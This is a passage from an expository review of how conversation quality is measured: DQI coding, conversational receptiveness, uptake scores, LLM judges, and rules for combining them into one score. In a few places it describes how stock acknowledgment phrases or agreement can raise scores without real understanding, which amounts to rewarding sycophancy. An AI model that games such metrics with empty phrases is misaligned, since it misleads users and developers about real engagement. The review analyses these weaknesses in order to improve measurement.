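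Expressed interest in the user often has no such test. Suppose a user asks how to treat blight on tomatoes, and the assistant ends its advice with "What got you into gardening?" The question might begin a friendship between neighbours. From an assistant, it may please a lonely user, but it won't improve the advice on blight, and it may only be a stock closing question. A classifier like Jigsaw's might score it as highly as "Are the plants in a greenhouse?", even though only the answer about the greenhouse could change the treatment. A developer can tell the two questions apart by giving the assistant different answers to each and checking whether its next advice changes when it should.

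## Acknowledging what the other person said

Asking good questions achieves little if the asker ignores the answers. Acknowledgment means showing that one has taken in what the other person said, whether or not one agrees. Four acts are easy to confuse: registering that someone spoke, restating their point correctly, granting that the point has merit, and agreeing with it.

Suppose a resident says, "A 20 limit on Mill Road won't make children safer, because drivers already ignore the 30 limit. The council should build a raised crossing instead." A neighbour who wants the lower limit could reply in any of these ways.

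| Act | Reply |
|---|---|
| Registering | "I hear you. I still want the 20 limit." |
| Restating | "So you think people who ignore one sign will ignore the next one, and only a crossing would slow them down. I still want the 20 limit." |
| Granting merit | "That's a fair point. I still want the 20 limit." |
| Agreeing | "You're right. Let's ask for the crossing." |

Only the second reply shows that the neighbour understood the argument. People can call a point fair without following it, agree with a conclusion for their own reasons, or restate an argument perfectly and still find no merit in it. For AI assistants, the difference between restating and agreeing matters most, because a measure that treats them alike rewards sycophancy.

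### Counterarguments in the Discourse Quality Index

The DQI covers acknowledgment under "respect toward counterarguments." Coders use this category only if someone has raised a counterargument or the speaker anticipates one. If there are several, coders assign one code for how the speaker treats them overall.

| Code | Rule | Example from the Commons debate |
|---|---|---|
| 0, ignored | The speaker doesn't address the counterargument | Robert Syms suggested that women's position was better than ever, and Jane Griffiths replied that she saw no reason for complacency |
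| 1, degraded | The speaker says something negative about the argument or its supporters, and nothing positive | Michael Fabricant told Barbara Follett that she knew all about illegal discrimination because her own party had practised it |
| 2, neutral | The speaker acknowledges the argument without praising or criticizing it | Teresa Gorman said, "I hear what the hon. Lady says" |
| 3, valued | The speaker says at least one positive thing about the argument, whatever else they say | Harriet Harman told Jacqui Lait that she "raises an important issue" |

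A response gets a 3 if it contains one positive remark, however many negative ones come with it. "You raise an important issue, but your plan is idiotic" gets a 3, while a careful and accurate restatement followed by a calm rebuttal gets a 2. The difference between a 2 and a 3 is therefore whether the response grants any merit to what the other person said, and restating their point earns no extra credit.

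Coders sometimes check whether a reply addresses the actual argument. Steenbergen and colleagues explain that Griffiths got a 0 because she only seemed to respond to Syms, who had said that things were improving, not that anyone could relax. The coders also considered tone. Fabricant began his reply with "The hon. Lady is absolutely right", which would have earned a 3 if they had taken it literally.

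The two coders agreed on this category in 50 of 56 speeches, but kappa was only 0.56. Both considered the category applicable in just five speeches, so at least 45 of the 50 agreements were that it did not apply.

Scoring engagement instead of praise doesn't necessarily make a scale more reliable. Liu's bachelor's thesis, *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models* (2026), uses a scale that gives the top score of 2 to speakers who engage substantively with the reasons for an opposing position. Liu and a second trained coder applied it to 200 Commons speeches on public safety. Liu gave a 2 to 48% of the speeches and the second coder to 1%, with a weighted kappa of 0.05. Liu had credited speakers who reframed the opposing position before answering it, while the second coder had credited only explicit rebuttals that named it. A combined score from four language models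 matched the second coder on 67% of speeches and Liu on 45%. Liu blames the codebook's wording, which permits both readings, and suggests adding worked examples.

### Conversational receptiveness

In *Conversational receptiveness* (2020), Yeomans, Minson and colleagues set out to measure how people's words show willingness to engage thoughtfully with opposing views. To find the signs of receptiveness, they asked readers which people sounded receptive and looked for the words that predicted the answers, rather than starting from a theory.

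Online workers wrote short replies to someone who disagreed with them about confrontations between police and minority suspects or about how universities handle accusations of sexual assault. Other workers, who disagreed with the writer, read the replies and rated how receptive the writer seemed on an 18-item questionnaire. Software then counted features of each reply, such as hedges and negations. A regression weighted these features to best predict the average rating and dropped those that added little.

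The first model was trained on 543 replies. Yeomans, Minson, Collins and Dorison later retrained it on 2,860 replies, with ratings from 5,454 people, in *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict*. These are the new weights.

| Feature | Example | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | "You are right" | 0.263 |
| Acknowledgment | "I understand" | 0.255 |
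| Subjectivity | "I think" | 0.047 |
| Hedges | "Perhaps" | 0.037 |
| Positive emotion | "Great" | 0.029 |
| Reasoning | "Because" | −0.004 |
| Negative emotion | "Terrible" | −0.006 |
| Disagreement | "I don't agree" | −0.023 |
| Limiters | "Just", "only" | −0.053 |
| Negations | "Never" | −0.071 |

The paper's table lists "I understand" under agreement and "I agree" under acknowledgment, probably by mistake, but the two weights are nearly equal either way. This is a problem for measuring acknowledgment alone, because a writer can raise the score about as much by conceding the argument as by showing that they understood it.

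The raters were not very consistent. When they ranked two replies to the same message, they chose the same order as other raters 60.6% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. The model's figure was 60.7%, so it is about as good as a single human rater, which is a low standard. *The Right Way to Talk across Divides*, a popular article by Gino, Minson and Yeomans, seems to overstate the raters' consistency when it says they were "in general agreement".

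People are also poor judges of their own receptiveness. In a study of government executives discussing contentious policies, Yeomans and colleagues found that executives rated as receptive by the algorithm and their partners were considered better teammates and advisers. Their self-ratings didn't predict how they were viewed as teammates and advisers. According to slides from the Harvard Kennedy School, people told to sound more receptive use the wrong cues, becoming polite and formal when they should be engaging with the other view.

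### Does "because" count against a speaker?

Gino and colleagues advise people to avoid "because" and "therefore", which they say can sound argumentative or condescending. This advice appears to contradict the DQI's justification scale, which gives higher codes to speakers who link their reasons to their conclusions.

In the retrained model, however, reasoning words have the smallest weight of any feature. Writers also used them only about once in 300 words, which further limits their effect on the score. At average rates of use, negations lower the score almost a hundred times as much as reasoning words do. Even so, a handout from Northwestern University still tells readers to limit "explanatory language".

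Writers can satisfy both measures, since the DQI doesn't require any particular connecting word. "At 20, drivers could stop sooner. Fewer children would get hurt" contains a complete inference without using "because". But someone following the advice might leave out the reason along with the word.

The negative weight on "because" reflects a correlation across whole replies, so it doesn't show that readers dislike reasons. A writer who uses "because" three times in 70 words has probably devoted most of the reply to their own case, and readers may have been reacting to the lack of acknowledgment of what the other person said.

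### Receptive language and later conflict

The best-known finding about later conflict comes from Wikipedia, where editors argue about changes on each article's talk page. Researchers compared threads that contained a personal attack with threads of similar length and date, about the same article, that didn't. Editors who wrote more receptive posts were less likely to be attacked by editors who disagreed with them.

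Yeomans and colleagues (2020) conclude that receptiveness at the start of a conversation "forestalls" escalation at the end, but this result is correlational, as they note in their own follow-up. Editors may write more receptively when the dispute is mild or the other editor seems reasonable, and such disputes would have stayed calm anyway.

In a training experiment, some participants spent five minutes learning a "receptiveness recipe" before replying to an essay they disagreed with, while others replied in their usual style. Readers who held the opposing view found the trained writers more persuasive and were more eager to work with them. This shows that wording affects how readers see the writer, but not that it prevents later quarrels.

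When researchers in the follow-up trained one person before a political discussion, the untrained opponent also wrote more receptively and thought better of the trained person. The opponents adopted receptive features beyond the ones they had just read, so they weren't only copying words. These experiments measured language and opinions, so the evidence on personal attacks still comes from the Wikipedia comparison.

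Outside the laboratory, the link between one person's receptiveness and the next person's was weak. Among students with opposing views in two online courses, a post that was one standard deviation more receptive received comments that were 0.11 standard deviations more receptive. The figure fell to 0.06 once the researchers controlled for the thread and for how receptively the commenter usually wrote.

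### Conversational uptake

Uptake occurs when a speaker builds on what the other person said, for example by repeating, rephrasing or asking about it. Measuring it requires looking at both turns, whereas the receptiveness model scores a reply on its own. *Measuring Conversational Uptake* (Demszky, Liu and colleagues, 2021) measured how well teachers built on their pupils' remarks.

Their idea is that a reply with uptake depends on the remark before it. If a pupil says, "'Cause you took away 10 and 70 minus 10 is 60," the reply "Why did we take away 10?" makes sense only after that remark, while "Pencils down, everyone" could follow almost anything. So one can measure dependence by how easily one can tell the real reply from replies picked at random from other exchanges.

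Let *P*(*t*, *s*) be the probability, as estimated by a model, that *t* is the real reply to the statement *s* and not a random one. Let *t*′ stand for the random replies. The score, called pointwise Jensen–Shannon divergence or pJSD, is

pJSD(*t*, *s*) = log 2 + ½ [log *P*(*t*, *s*) + average of log(1 − *P*(*t*′, *s*))]

The published formula has a minus sign before the ½, which looks like a misprint because it would lower the score of replies that fit better. With a plus sign, the score is 0 if the model can't tell real replies from random ones and gives each a probability of 0.5. If it gives the real reply 0.9 and each random one 0.1, the score is about 0.59 (with natural logarithms), and the maximum is 0.69. Only the term log *P*(*t*, *s*) changes with the reply, so in practice the researchers use the model's probability as the score.

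The model was trained on 259,000 real pairs of turns, each alongside three random pairings. This training needed no human labels for uptake, because a transcript shows which reply was real.

To validate the score, Demszky and colleagues asked experienced maths teachers and classroom observers to rate 2,246 exchanges from lessons for nine- to eleven-year-olds. Three raters scored each exchange low, mid or high for how far the teacher showed that they were following what the pupil was saying or trying to say. The raters agreed only moderately, with one rater's scores correlating on average at 0.47 with the mean of the other two. The model's scores correlated at 0.54 with the average rating.

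Later researchers have used "uptake" to mean other things. *DeliChess* (2026), a collection of group discussions about chess puzzles, counts a request for reasoning as taken up if another speaker gives reasons within the next three messages, even if that speaker would have given them anyway. In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026), an LLM judge rates students' uptake of a chatbot's guidance on a scale from +1 to −1. The score measures who is leading the conversation, so students who reject the chatbot's approach get −1 even if they have understood it completely and found a mistake in it.

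### Why repetition is a weak substitute

A much simpler measure is the share of the pupil's words that the teacher repeats, leaving out common words such as "the". Its correlation with the teachers' ratings was 0.52, nearly as high as pJSD's. Demszky and colleagues then compared both measures with outcomes in three settings. The coefficients show how much the outcome changes, in standard deviations, when the measure rises by one standard deviation.

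| Setting | Outcome | pJSD | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths classrooms | Teacher's use of pupils' contributions | 0.101 | 0.113 |
| Maths classrooms | Quality of instruction | 0.091 | 0.121 |
| Simulated literature lessons | Quality of feedback | 0.127 | 0.123 |
| Written one-to-one tutoring | Student's satisfaction | 0.069 | 0.008* |
| Written one-to-one tutoring | Reviewer's rating of the tutor | 0.063 | 0.021* |

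\* Not statistically significant.

In classrooms, repetition predicted outcomes at least as well as pJSD. A teacher who repeats a quiet pupil's answer makes sure everyone hears it. In written tutoring, repetition predicted none of the outcomes, perhaps because students can already see their own words on the screen. A chat with an AI assistant is much more like written tutoring than a classroom, so developers have little reason to count repeated words. Even pJSD is only weakly linked to the tutoring outcomes, and all of these results are correlations.

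Measuring repetition also misses good replies that use new words. In one exchange, a pupil explained multiplication as adding nine over and over, and the teacher answered, "Okay, so repeated addition." Prompts to say more, such as "How did you know?", may repeat none of the pupil's words, though education researchers consider them a clear sign of uptake.

Both measures wrongly ranked one of the clearest acknowledgments in the bottom quarter. A pupil noticed that the teacher had written a one instead of a two, and the teacher said, "Yes I did, thank you," and corrected the mistake.

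### Measures of listening

Political scientists who study deliberation approach acknowledgment through listening. They can't observe listening directly, so they have mostly measured whether people respond. Scudder (2022) objects to this proxy in *Measuring Democratic Listening*. A careful listener who says nothing gets the same score as someone who wasn't listening, and people can respond at length to a point they barely heard.

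Scudder's alternative, the Listening Quality Index, combines existing measures with new ones on a "lexical" scale, a term from the philosopher John Rawls. The scale works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. A speaker therefore can't make up for failing a more basic component by doing well on a later one, as they could if the component scores were added.

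The index is meant to measure uptake in another sense. Choucair (2025), in *Mapping and Measuring Listening in Public Communication Settings*, quotes Scudder's definition of uptake as "giving due consideration to the arguments, stories, and perspectives" of other citizens, which doesn't require agreement. Choucair divides listening into attentiveness, openness and responsiveness, each of which comes in degrees. The lowest degree of attentiveness is noticing that someone is speaking, which is close to registering. A higher degree is following what they mean, which is necessary for restating it correctly.

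Other researchers have looked for reciprocity between comments. According to *Promoting Constructive Deliberation* (2024), Esau and Friess define a reciprocal comment as one that is on topic, respectful and reasoned. This definition is stricter than counting replies, but a comment can meet all three conditions and still get the other person's argument wrong.

Researchers can also ask speakers how much they felt heard. In *The Evidentiary Basis for Political Listening*, Vogel and Gastil reviewed 50 studies that measured this in non-political conversations between two people. Speakers know better than any coder what they meant, but they can feel heard without having been understood, and a warm manner may be enough to produce that feeling.

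### "I hear you", followed by a misstatement

Suppose the neighbour answers the resident, "I hear you. You think drivers on Mill Road should be free to ignore the limit, but children need protecting." The resident said that drivers do ignore the limit, not that they should be free to. The neighbour has acknowledged the comment but misunderstood it.

DQI coders could give this reply a 2, as they did when Gorman said much the same thing, or a 0, as they did when Griffiths answered a claim that Syms hadn't made. The score depends on whether they compare the reply with the original statement. The receptiveness model can't make that comparison because the code that computes its score, *R/receptiveness.R* (2025), takes only the reply as input. Misstating what the other person said therefore doesn't lower the score. If the software recognizes "I hear you" as acknowledgment, the phrase raises the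 score, so stock phrases are an easy way to score well.

Counting repeated words favours the misstatement. The reply reuses six of the resident's content words: "drivers", "Mill", "Road", "ignore", "limit" and "children". An accurate paraphrase might reuse none of the resident's content words, for example, "You expect people who speed now to keep speeding whatever the sign says, so you'd rather have something that forces them to slow down." The pJSD model would probably also give the misstatement a fairly high score, because the reply plainly depends on a conversation about speeding on Mill Road, even though it misrepresents what the resident said.

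| Measure | Which of the four acts it detects | Effect of the misstatement |
|---|---|---|
| DQI counterargument scale | Registering (2) and granting merit (3) | Lowers the score only if the coder notices it |
| Conversational receptiveness | Phrases typical of registering, granting merit and agreeing, combined in one score | None |
| Share of words repeated | None reliably, though people often repeat words when restating | Can raise the score |
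| Conversational uptake (pJSD) | Registering this particular statement | Probably little |
| Listening as due consideration | Registering and understanding, with or without agreement | Should lower the score, if the rater compares the two turns |

*Fluency Without Evidence* (2026) used a stricter rule for replies that only register what was said. Its coders recorded low uptake when students told an AI assistant "I understand" and then asked about something unrelated. Under that rule, the neighbour would get no credit for "I hear you" but might get some for staying on the subject.

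None of the three automatic scores measures whether a restatement is correct. A human or machine rater has to judge that by reading both turns and comparing their claims. Raters may still disagree about what the original meant. The resident could believe that lower limits never work, or only that they don't work without enforcement, and a restatement that fits one reading would be wrong under the other.

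## Automatic scoring and the single combined score

Trained raters are too slow and expensive to score every comment on a news site or every reply in a training run. Researchers have automated the work in three ways. In the oldest, a program looks for words on a list, such as insults. Anyone can see why a comment got its score, but the program can't tell "you idiot" from "I felt like an idiot". A trained classifier learns from comments that people have labelled, so it can pick up combinations of words that nobody thought to list. An LLM judge can work from written instructions alone.

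Deliberation research also moved from counting words to training models. *AQuA* (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) traces this change from a 2015 study that scored Swiss parliamentary debates with a word-count dictionary to DelibAnalysis, a 2020 program that learned to predict Discourse Quality Index codes. Researchers now often give the codebook to a language model.

### Three kinds of tool on the same comments

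*Can we use automated approaches to measure the quality of online political discussion?* (Stolwijk, Boukes and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 50 automatic measures with human coding of 3,862 YouTube and Twitter comments on videos from American television shows, including *60 Minutes*, *Hannity* and *The Daily Show*. Coders marked whether each comment was uncivil, responded to another user, gave reasons or background information ("rationality"), and expressed liberal or conservative views.

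The table shows how well the coders agreed and the best F1 for three kinds of tool. The figures come from the study's supplement, *Automatedly Measuring Deliberative Quality*. F1 here measures how well a tool finds the comments that have the quality.

| Quality | Alpha between coders | Best word list or formula | Best older classifier | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incivility | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
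| Rationality | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Liberal views | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Conservative views | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.64 |

Small differences between the columns mean little, because the language model's figures come from 3,089 of the comments and the other figures come from the remaining 773. Stolwijk and colleagues found that newer methods did better overall, but how much better depended on the quality being measured. They also found that tools of the same kind varied widely. F1 for the six incivility word lists ranged from 0.19 to 0.59. One list was right 94% of the time when it flagged a comment as uncivil, but it found only 12% of the uncivil comments.

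A program that called every comment uncivil would score higher than any of the word lists. About 47% of the 773 comments were uncivil, so its F1 would be 0.64. For rationality, calling every comment rational would give an F1 of 0.32, almost the same as the best formula's score. That formula measures how difficult a text is to read.

The low scores for rationality are partly due to unreliable labels. The coders agreed on 70% of comments, but the label was rare enough that alpha was just 0.23. When a tool disagrees with labels this unreliable, there is often no way to know which is wrong. Llama 3.1 and the GPT-4 models in the study are also two years old, but using a better model wouldn't make the labels more reliable.

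The choice of prompt could greatly change how often a model labeled comments rational, even when F1 barely changed. Llama's F1 for rationality was 0.46 with one short question and 0.47 with a set of longer prompts that followed the codebook almost word for word. Yet the supplement's figures imply that it labeled about 10% of comments rational with the short prompt and about 52% with the longer ones, compared with 18% for the coders. Perhaps each extra question gave the model another opportunity to label a comment rational. Estimates of how much reasoning goes on in comment sections could therefore differ fivefold between prompts, even with the same model and comments.

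### Language models score the Knesset

Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues (2026), in *From DQI to C-DQI*, had language models both write and apply the codebooks. They compared four approaches. One used the original Discourse Quality Index. For the other three, Google's models wrote categories based on academic literature, on ten transcripts of committee meetings in the Israeli parliament (the Knesset), or on both. The transcript-based codebook had three versions, one from an English prompt, one from a Hebrew prompt, and one that the researchers merged and corrected.

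Six models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and a model specialized in Hebrew, then scored 100 other Knesset transcripts. They processed each transcript in segments of up to 1,500 words and scored every segment in every category. The Computational Discourse Quality Index (C-DQI) averages each category's scores over the segments and then averages the category results.

| Source of the codebook | Alpha between models | Most reliable category | Least reliable category | Correlation with the proxy |
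|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DQI | 0.40 | Respect toward groups (0.60) | Level of justification (0.08) | 0.59 |
| Academic literature | 0.49 | Respect and civility (0.79) | Level of justification (0.20) | 0.66 |
| Transcripts, three versions | 0.57–0.58 | Decorum (0.80–0.83) | Emotional regulation (0.15 and 0.19) or the chair's efficiency (0.36) | 0.59–0.62 |
| Both | 0.46 | Civility and conflict management (0.69) | The chair's effectiveness (0.22) | 0.61 |

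The models agreed best with the codebooks drawn from transcripts, but these codebooks also cover things that are easier to judge. They all leave out the level of justification and include decorum, which covers things like shouting and talking over others. Their higher alpha therefore doesn't show that they measure the same construct more reliably.

The alpha of 0.08 for justification may be due more to the unit of analysis than to the models. The DQI was designed for single speeches, on which its two human coders agreed much better. The Knesset segments contain about 50 turns on average, and the codebook required the models to assign the highest level reached. In 50 turns, someone will often give two complete reasons, so many segments may deserve the top code, which leaves little real variation for the models to agree on.

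The last column is meant to show validity. Shizgal and colleagues compared each codebook's overall scores with a proxy for discussion quality, but the proxy is another LLM judge. GPT-6-luna, which hadn't applied any of the codebooks, scored 36,341 three-turn exchanges as 1 or 0. A meeting's proxy score is its share of 1s. An exchange needs both respect and reasons to get a 1, and a question counts only if it addresses a disputed policy with reasons, so a committee member who sincerely asks an expert to explain something would usually get a 0.

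To check the proxy against human judgment, two annotators rated 162 exchanges, with an alpha of 0.79. The researchers discarded the 14 on which the annotators disagreed, so the check used the easier cases. GPT-6-luna matched the human label on 82% of the 50 exchanges held back for the final test. Always answering 0 would have matched 72%, since 36 of the 50 were labeled 0. The model's macro F1, which gives both labels equal weight, was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for always answering 0, so it recognized many of the good exchanges.

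The correlations of 0.59 to 0.66 therefore show only that LLM judges with different instructions rank the meetings somewhat alike, not that people would rank whole meetings the same way. The correlations could be just as high if every model wrongly scored calm meetings as thoughtful.

### Why agreement between judges is not validity

Shizgal and colleagues argue that models from different developers have different biases, so agreement between them suggests that a codebook is clear. This is reasonable for biases the models don't share, but *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out that using several judges and reporting their agreement doesn't address the biases they do share. LLM judges' ratings of how verbose replies were correlated with the replies' length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters, who evidently considered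 more than length.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that pooling repeated judgments added little when their errors were correlated. Stronger judges still favored long answers and answers in a particular position, but less so. Replacing the judge could also change the score of an unchanged reply, much as Jigsaw's retraining of Perspective did.

Even the tone of the prompt can affect a judge's scores. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026) found that the prompt's politeness seemed mainly to change how strictly the judge rated relevance, not how well it told relevant items from irrelevant ones. A score of 3 from one prompt may therefore not be comparable with a 3 from another.

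*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more direct test of validity. A valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit doesn't affect the quality being measured, and change it when an edit does. A judge that gives every text the same score passes the first half of this test but fails the second, even though two such judges would always agree.

They tested the construct of overclaiming, meaning whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits changed only a sentence's formatting, word order or formality. Others broadened a claim, for instance by extending a result from one river basin to all basins, or made it sound more certain, for instance by deleting "may". Three people labelled each edit without knowing its purpose, and an edit counted only if most of them read it as intended.

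Seven models kept their verdict on 94.5% of the edits that preserved the construct, but changed it on only 31.9% of those that altered it. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, changing its verdict on 56.1% of the altering edits. The models did worst when the edit deleted a hedge, changing their verdict only 21% of the time. Most of them are small and cheap, so stronger models might do better, but developers often choose cheap judges when they have many replies to score.

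These results concern scientific claims, but the same test can be applied to conversation. Chen and colleagues note that whether an edit leaves the measured quality unchanged depends on which quality is being measured. Making a sentence more formal should change its score for tone but not its score for overclaiming. A developer could test a judge of constructiveness by editing a comment such as "The council should cut the limit to 20. Drivers could stop sooner when a child runs out."

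| Edit | Reasoning score should | Civility score should |
|---|---|---|
| Add "you clowns" at the end | Stay the same | Fall |
| Delete the second sentence | Fall | Stay the same |
| Replace "cut" with "reduce" | Stay the same | Stay the same |

A judge that relies on one overall impression would lower both scores after either edit. Comparing its scores with those of similar judges wouldn't reveal the problem.

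### Do language models prefer politeness to logic?

The study of balanced and logical comments by Shahid and colleagues offers some evidence. Both people and GPT-4 preferred the balanced comment to the logical one, but GPT-4 chose it more consistently, in 84% of pairs compared with 68% for people. The gap is real, but the odds ratio of 2.46 (84 to 16 against 68 to 32) makes it look larger than it is.

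The reasons GPT-4 and people selected also differed only modestly. Politeness made up 24% of GPT-4's selections and 18% of people's, and balance made up 25% and 18%.

This doesn't show that GPT-4 would reward a polite comment with no argument over a rude one with a good argument, because it was never given such a pair. GPT-4 had written all the comments, and the two kinds scored about the same on a measure of politeness. It preferred balanced comments and explained its choice partly by citing politeness, but a model's explanation may not describe what influenced it.

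Chen and colleagues' newer judges changed their verdict 5.3% of the time when an edit altered only how formal a claim sounded. Judges with a narrow criterion, in this case overclaiming, can therefore mostly ignore one aspect of style. The same may not hold for politeness, which is different from formality, or for judges scoring how "constructive" a conversation is, which is a much vaguer criterion.

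### AQuA's weighted sum

A platform that ranks comments needs a single score for each comment, and a developer who trains a model with a reward needs one for each output. If each quality is scored separately, the scores must then be combined, and the DQI's instructions don't prescribe a way to do this.

AQuA does. It adds 20 small networks, called adapters, to the language model BERT. Each adapter predicts how clearly a comment shows one feature, from 0 to 3. If *f*ₖ(*x*) is the prediction for feature *k* in comment *x*, and *w*ₖ is the weight of that feature, the combined score is

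*s*(*x*) = *w*₁*f*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*f*₂(*x*) + … + *w*₂₀*f*₂₀(*x*)

The researchers then rescale the result so that the lowest possible score is 0 and the highest is 5.

The weights come from 1,742 German comments. Trained coders scored each comment's features, and nine crowd workers per comment judged whether it enriched the discussion. Each weight is the correlation between the coders' scores for a feature and the crowd's majority verdict, so the features most strongly associated with enriching comments get the highest weights. Here are ten of the weights.

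| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Proposes a solution | 0.395 |
| Justifies a statement | 0.290 |
| Refers to another user's personal characteristics | 0.211 |
| Tells a personal story | 0.106 |
| Treats a group or person unfairly | 0.029 |
| Expresses respect or thanks | 0.007 |
| Refers to what other comments say | −0.028 |
| Insults someone | −0.059 |
| Asks a genuine question | −0.073 |
| Uses sarcasm | −0.152 |

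By these weights, asking a genuine question lowers the score more than insulting someone does, and engaging with another comment also lowers it slightly. Discrimination slightly raises the score. Behrendt and colleagues call the large weight for personal characteristics surprising, but it depends on what the crowd thought of a single comment. Only 178 of the comments had a label for this feature, and it was present in just one. The weight for discrimination depends on eight comments.

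Rare features also tend to get small weights, even if readers care about them. Only about 4% of the comments contained an insult, so insults can't explain much of the difference between comments that readers found enriching and the rest. Common features that occur together tend to get too much weight. A comment that justifies its claims is also likely to state facts and stay on topic, and AQuA rewards all three separately, although readers may have been responding to one underlying quality.

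In Europolis, a set of transcripts of citizens discussing migration and climate change, the three contributions with the lowest AQuA scores were all questions. One asked a speaker named Udo how far the problem of migrant workers was growing. It scored 0.94, below the 1.25 that a comment with none of the 20 features would score. Human coders had given the question credit for interacting with others.

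AQuA matched human labels better in a test on English news comments, with an F1 of 0.82 for constructiveness, although the researchers chose the cut-off that worked best on those comments. This result fits the moderators' meaning of "constructive", which is that a good comment adds something. But AQuA is a poor measure of curiosity and acknowledgment, because both can lower the score.

*Supporting Online Discussions* (2024) describes adding AQuA to the participation platform adhocracy+, with a threshold for identifying high-quality comments. A short clarifying question is unlikely to reach that threshold. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) used AQuA to compare discussions among language models with human discussions in Europolis. The average scores were nearly the same, 2.94 for the models and 2.98 for people, but the models' scores varied far less (standard deviations of about 0.13 and 0.43).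 The study treats these results only as evidence that the models follow the procedures of good discussion.

### Averages, gates and minimums

Averaging avoids estimating weights, but it still involves choices about how much each quality counts. In Shizgal and colleagues' version of the DQI, three of the seven categories concern respect, so respect makes up three-sevenths of the total. They also stretched every category to the same range, from 1 to 4. Participation has only two codes, which become 1 and 4, so being prevented from speaking lowers the score as much as giving no reasons instead of two complete ones. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) instead adds up the scores for an adapted DQI. In a plain sum, categories with more codes can contribute more points.

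Both rules let a strength in one quality make up for a weakness in another. A gate prevents this for one chosen quality. *Agora* (2026), which scores statements meant to express a group's consensus, gives invalid statements 0 and scores the rest on specificity, justification and acknowledgment of other perspectives. These three count equally because the researchers found no strong theoretical reason to favour one. A minimum prevents this for every quality by giving a comment the score of its weakest one. Scudder's Listening Quality Index is also stricter than an average.

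The Mill Road example shows how much the rule matters. The resident said that drivers there ignore the limit of 30 and that the council should build a raised crossing. One neighbour replies, "Thank you for such a thoughtful comment. You think drivers who ignore one limit will ignore a lower one, so only a crossing would slow them down. Where would you put it? I'd still like the 20 limit."

Another replies, "What nonsense. Some drivers ignore the 30, but most don't, and at 20 they could stop sooner when a child runs out. A crossing slows traffic in one spot, but children cross all along the road. Why leave the rest at 30?"

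On scales from 1 to 4, a rater might score them like this.

| Reply | Reasoning | Civility | Curiosity | Acknowledgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite and empty | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Blunt and well argued | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The combined score then depends on the rule.

| Rule | Polite and empty | Blunt and well argued | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.25 | 2.75 | Polite |
| Weighted average, reasoning 40%, the rest 20% each | 2.80 | 3.00 | Blunt |
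| Minimum | 1 | 2 | Blunt |
| Average, but 0 if reasoning is below 2 | 0 | 2.75 | Blunt |
| Average, but 0 if civility is below 3 | 3.25 | 0 | Polite |
| AQuA's weights for the four closest features | 1.04 | 1.81 | Blunt |

The last row shifts the scores to AQuA's range of 0 to 3, uses AQuA's weights for justification, respect, genuine questions and references to other comments, and sets the other 16 features to 0. A comment with no features scores 1.25. The polite reply scores lower because AQuA subtracts more for the reply's question and restatement than it adds for the thanks.

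A modest change in the weights can reverse which reply scores higher. If reasoning has weight *w* and the other three qualities share the rest equally, the polite reply scores 4 − 3*w* and the blunt one scores 7/3 + 5*w*/3. The two are equal when *w* = 5/14, or about 36%. Equal weighting gives reasoning 25%, which favors the polite reply, but a developer who gave reasoning one and a half times that weight would choose the blunt one.

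The minimum rises only when the weakest quality improves, so the blunt reply would still score 2 if it gave only a bare hint of its reasons. The minimum is also very sensitive to errors. Suppose a reply deserves a 3 on all four qualities, and a judge scores each one independently, going a point too low a quarter of the time and a point too high a quarter of the time. The average would be right in the long run, but the minimum would be too low whenever at least one score was too low, which has a probability of 1 − (3/4)⁴, or 68%.

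That is a serious drawback when models agree as little about reasoning as they did on the Knesset transcripts, because the least reliable score would often decide the result. A gate with a low threshold is less vulnerable to this problem, because a judge that struggles to tell two complete reasons from three may still recognize a reply that gives none. A developer can check that one distinction against human labels before relying on it.

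## Whether higher scores go with better conversations

Researchers usually validate a conversation score by comparing it with people's judgments of the same text. They much less often check whether it predicts outcomes that matter to the participants, such as whether they settle a dispute or think better of an opponent. Much of the evidence on those outcomes is correlational.

### What the review of 123 indicators found

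Gillespie and Goddard took their 123 indicators from 67 studies of public, written online discussions. An indicator is anything a study measured in the text, such as incivility, justifications or disagreement. They rated each indicator for reliability, criterion validity and construct validity.

An indicator got a high reliability rating if its statistic was above 0.70 and a middling one if it was at least 0.50. The statistic could be kappa or alpha for human coders, or F1 for a trained classifier. Fixed programs such as word counters got a high rating automatically. Studies relied only on human coders for 100 of the indicators, and 54 of these got a low rating. But an indicator also got a low rating if no study reported a statistic for it. The reported coder statistics averaged 0.78, so most of the low ratings probably reflect missing statistics rather than disagreement between coders.

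To rate well on criterion validity, an indicator had to correlate with something outside the text. Few indicators rated well, mostly because few researchers had checked for such a correlation rather than because the indicators had failed. Researchers more often studied what affects an indicator than what it predicts. For example, they might test whether anonymity makes comments less civil and assume that less civil comments are worse. The review also excluded conversations staged for experiments, such as those on receptiveness and on asking questions.

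Hopp and colleagues (2020) found that people who said they were often uncivil online also got higher incivility scores from Perspective for their Facebook and Twitter posts. This supports Perspective as a measure of incivility, but it doesn't show that incivility makes a discussion go worse.

To rate construct validity, eleven people trained in psychology or linguistics, including Gillespie and Goddard, sorted the indicators into six dimensions of deliberation (rationality, civility, equality, interactivity, constructiveness and concern for the common good) or "other". Alpha for the sorting was 0.39. Of the 77 indicators that clearly belonged to one dimension, 74 belonged to rationality or civility, three to equality and none to constructiveness.

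Gillespie and Goddard think the dimensions overlap. For instance, antisocial behavior is the opposite of civility but also of constructiveness, which they define as working toward a shared result. High construct validity in this review also means less than usual. It shows that people could tell what an indicator was supposed to measure, but not that its scores measure it.

### How a comment section looks to readers

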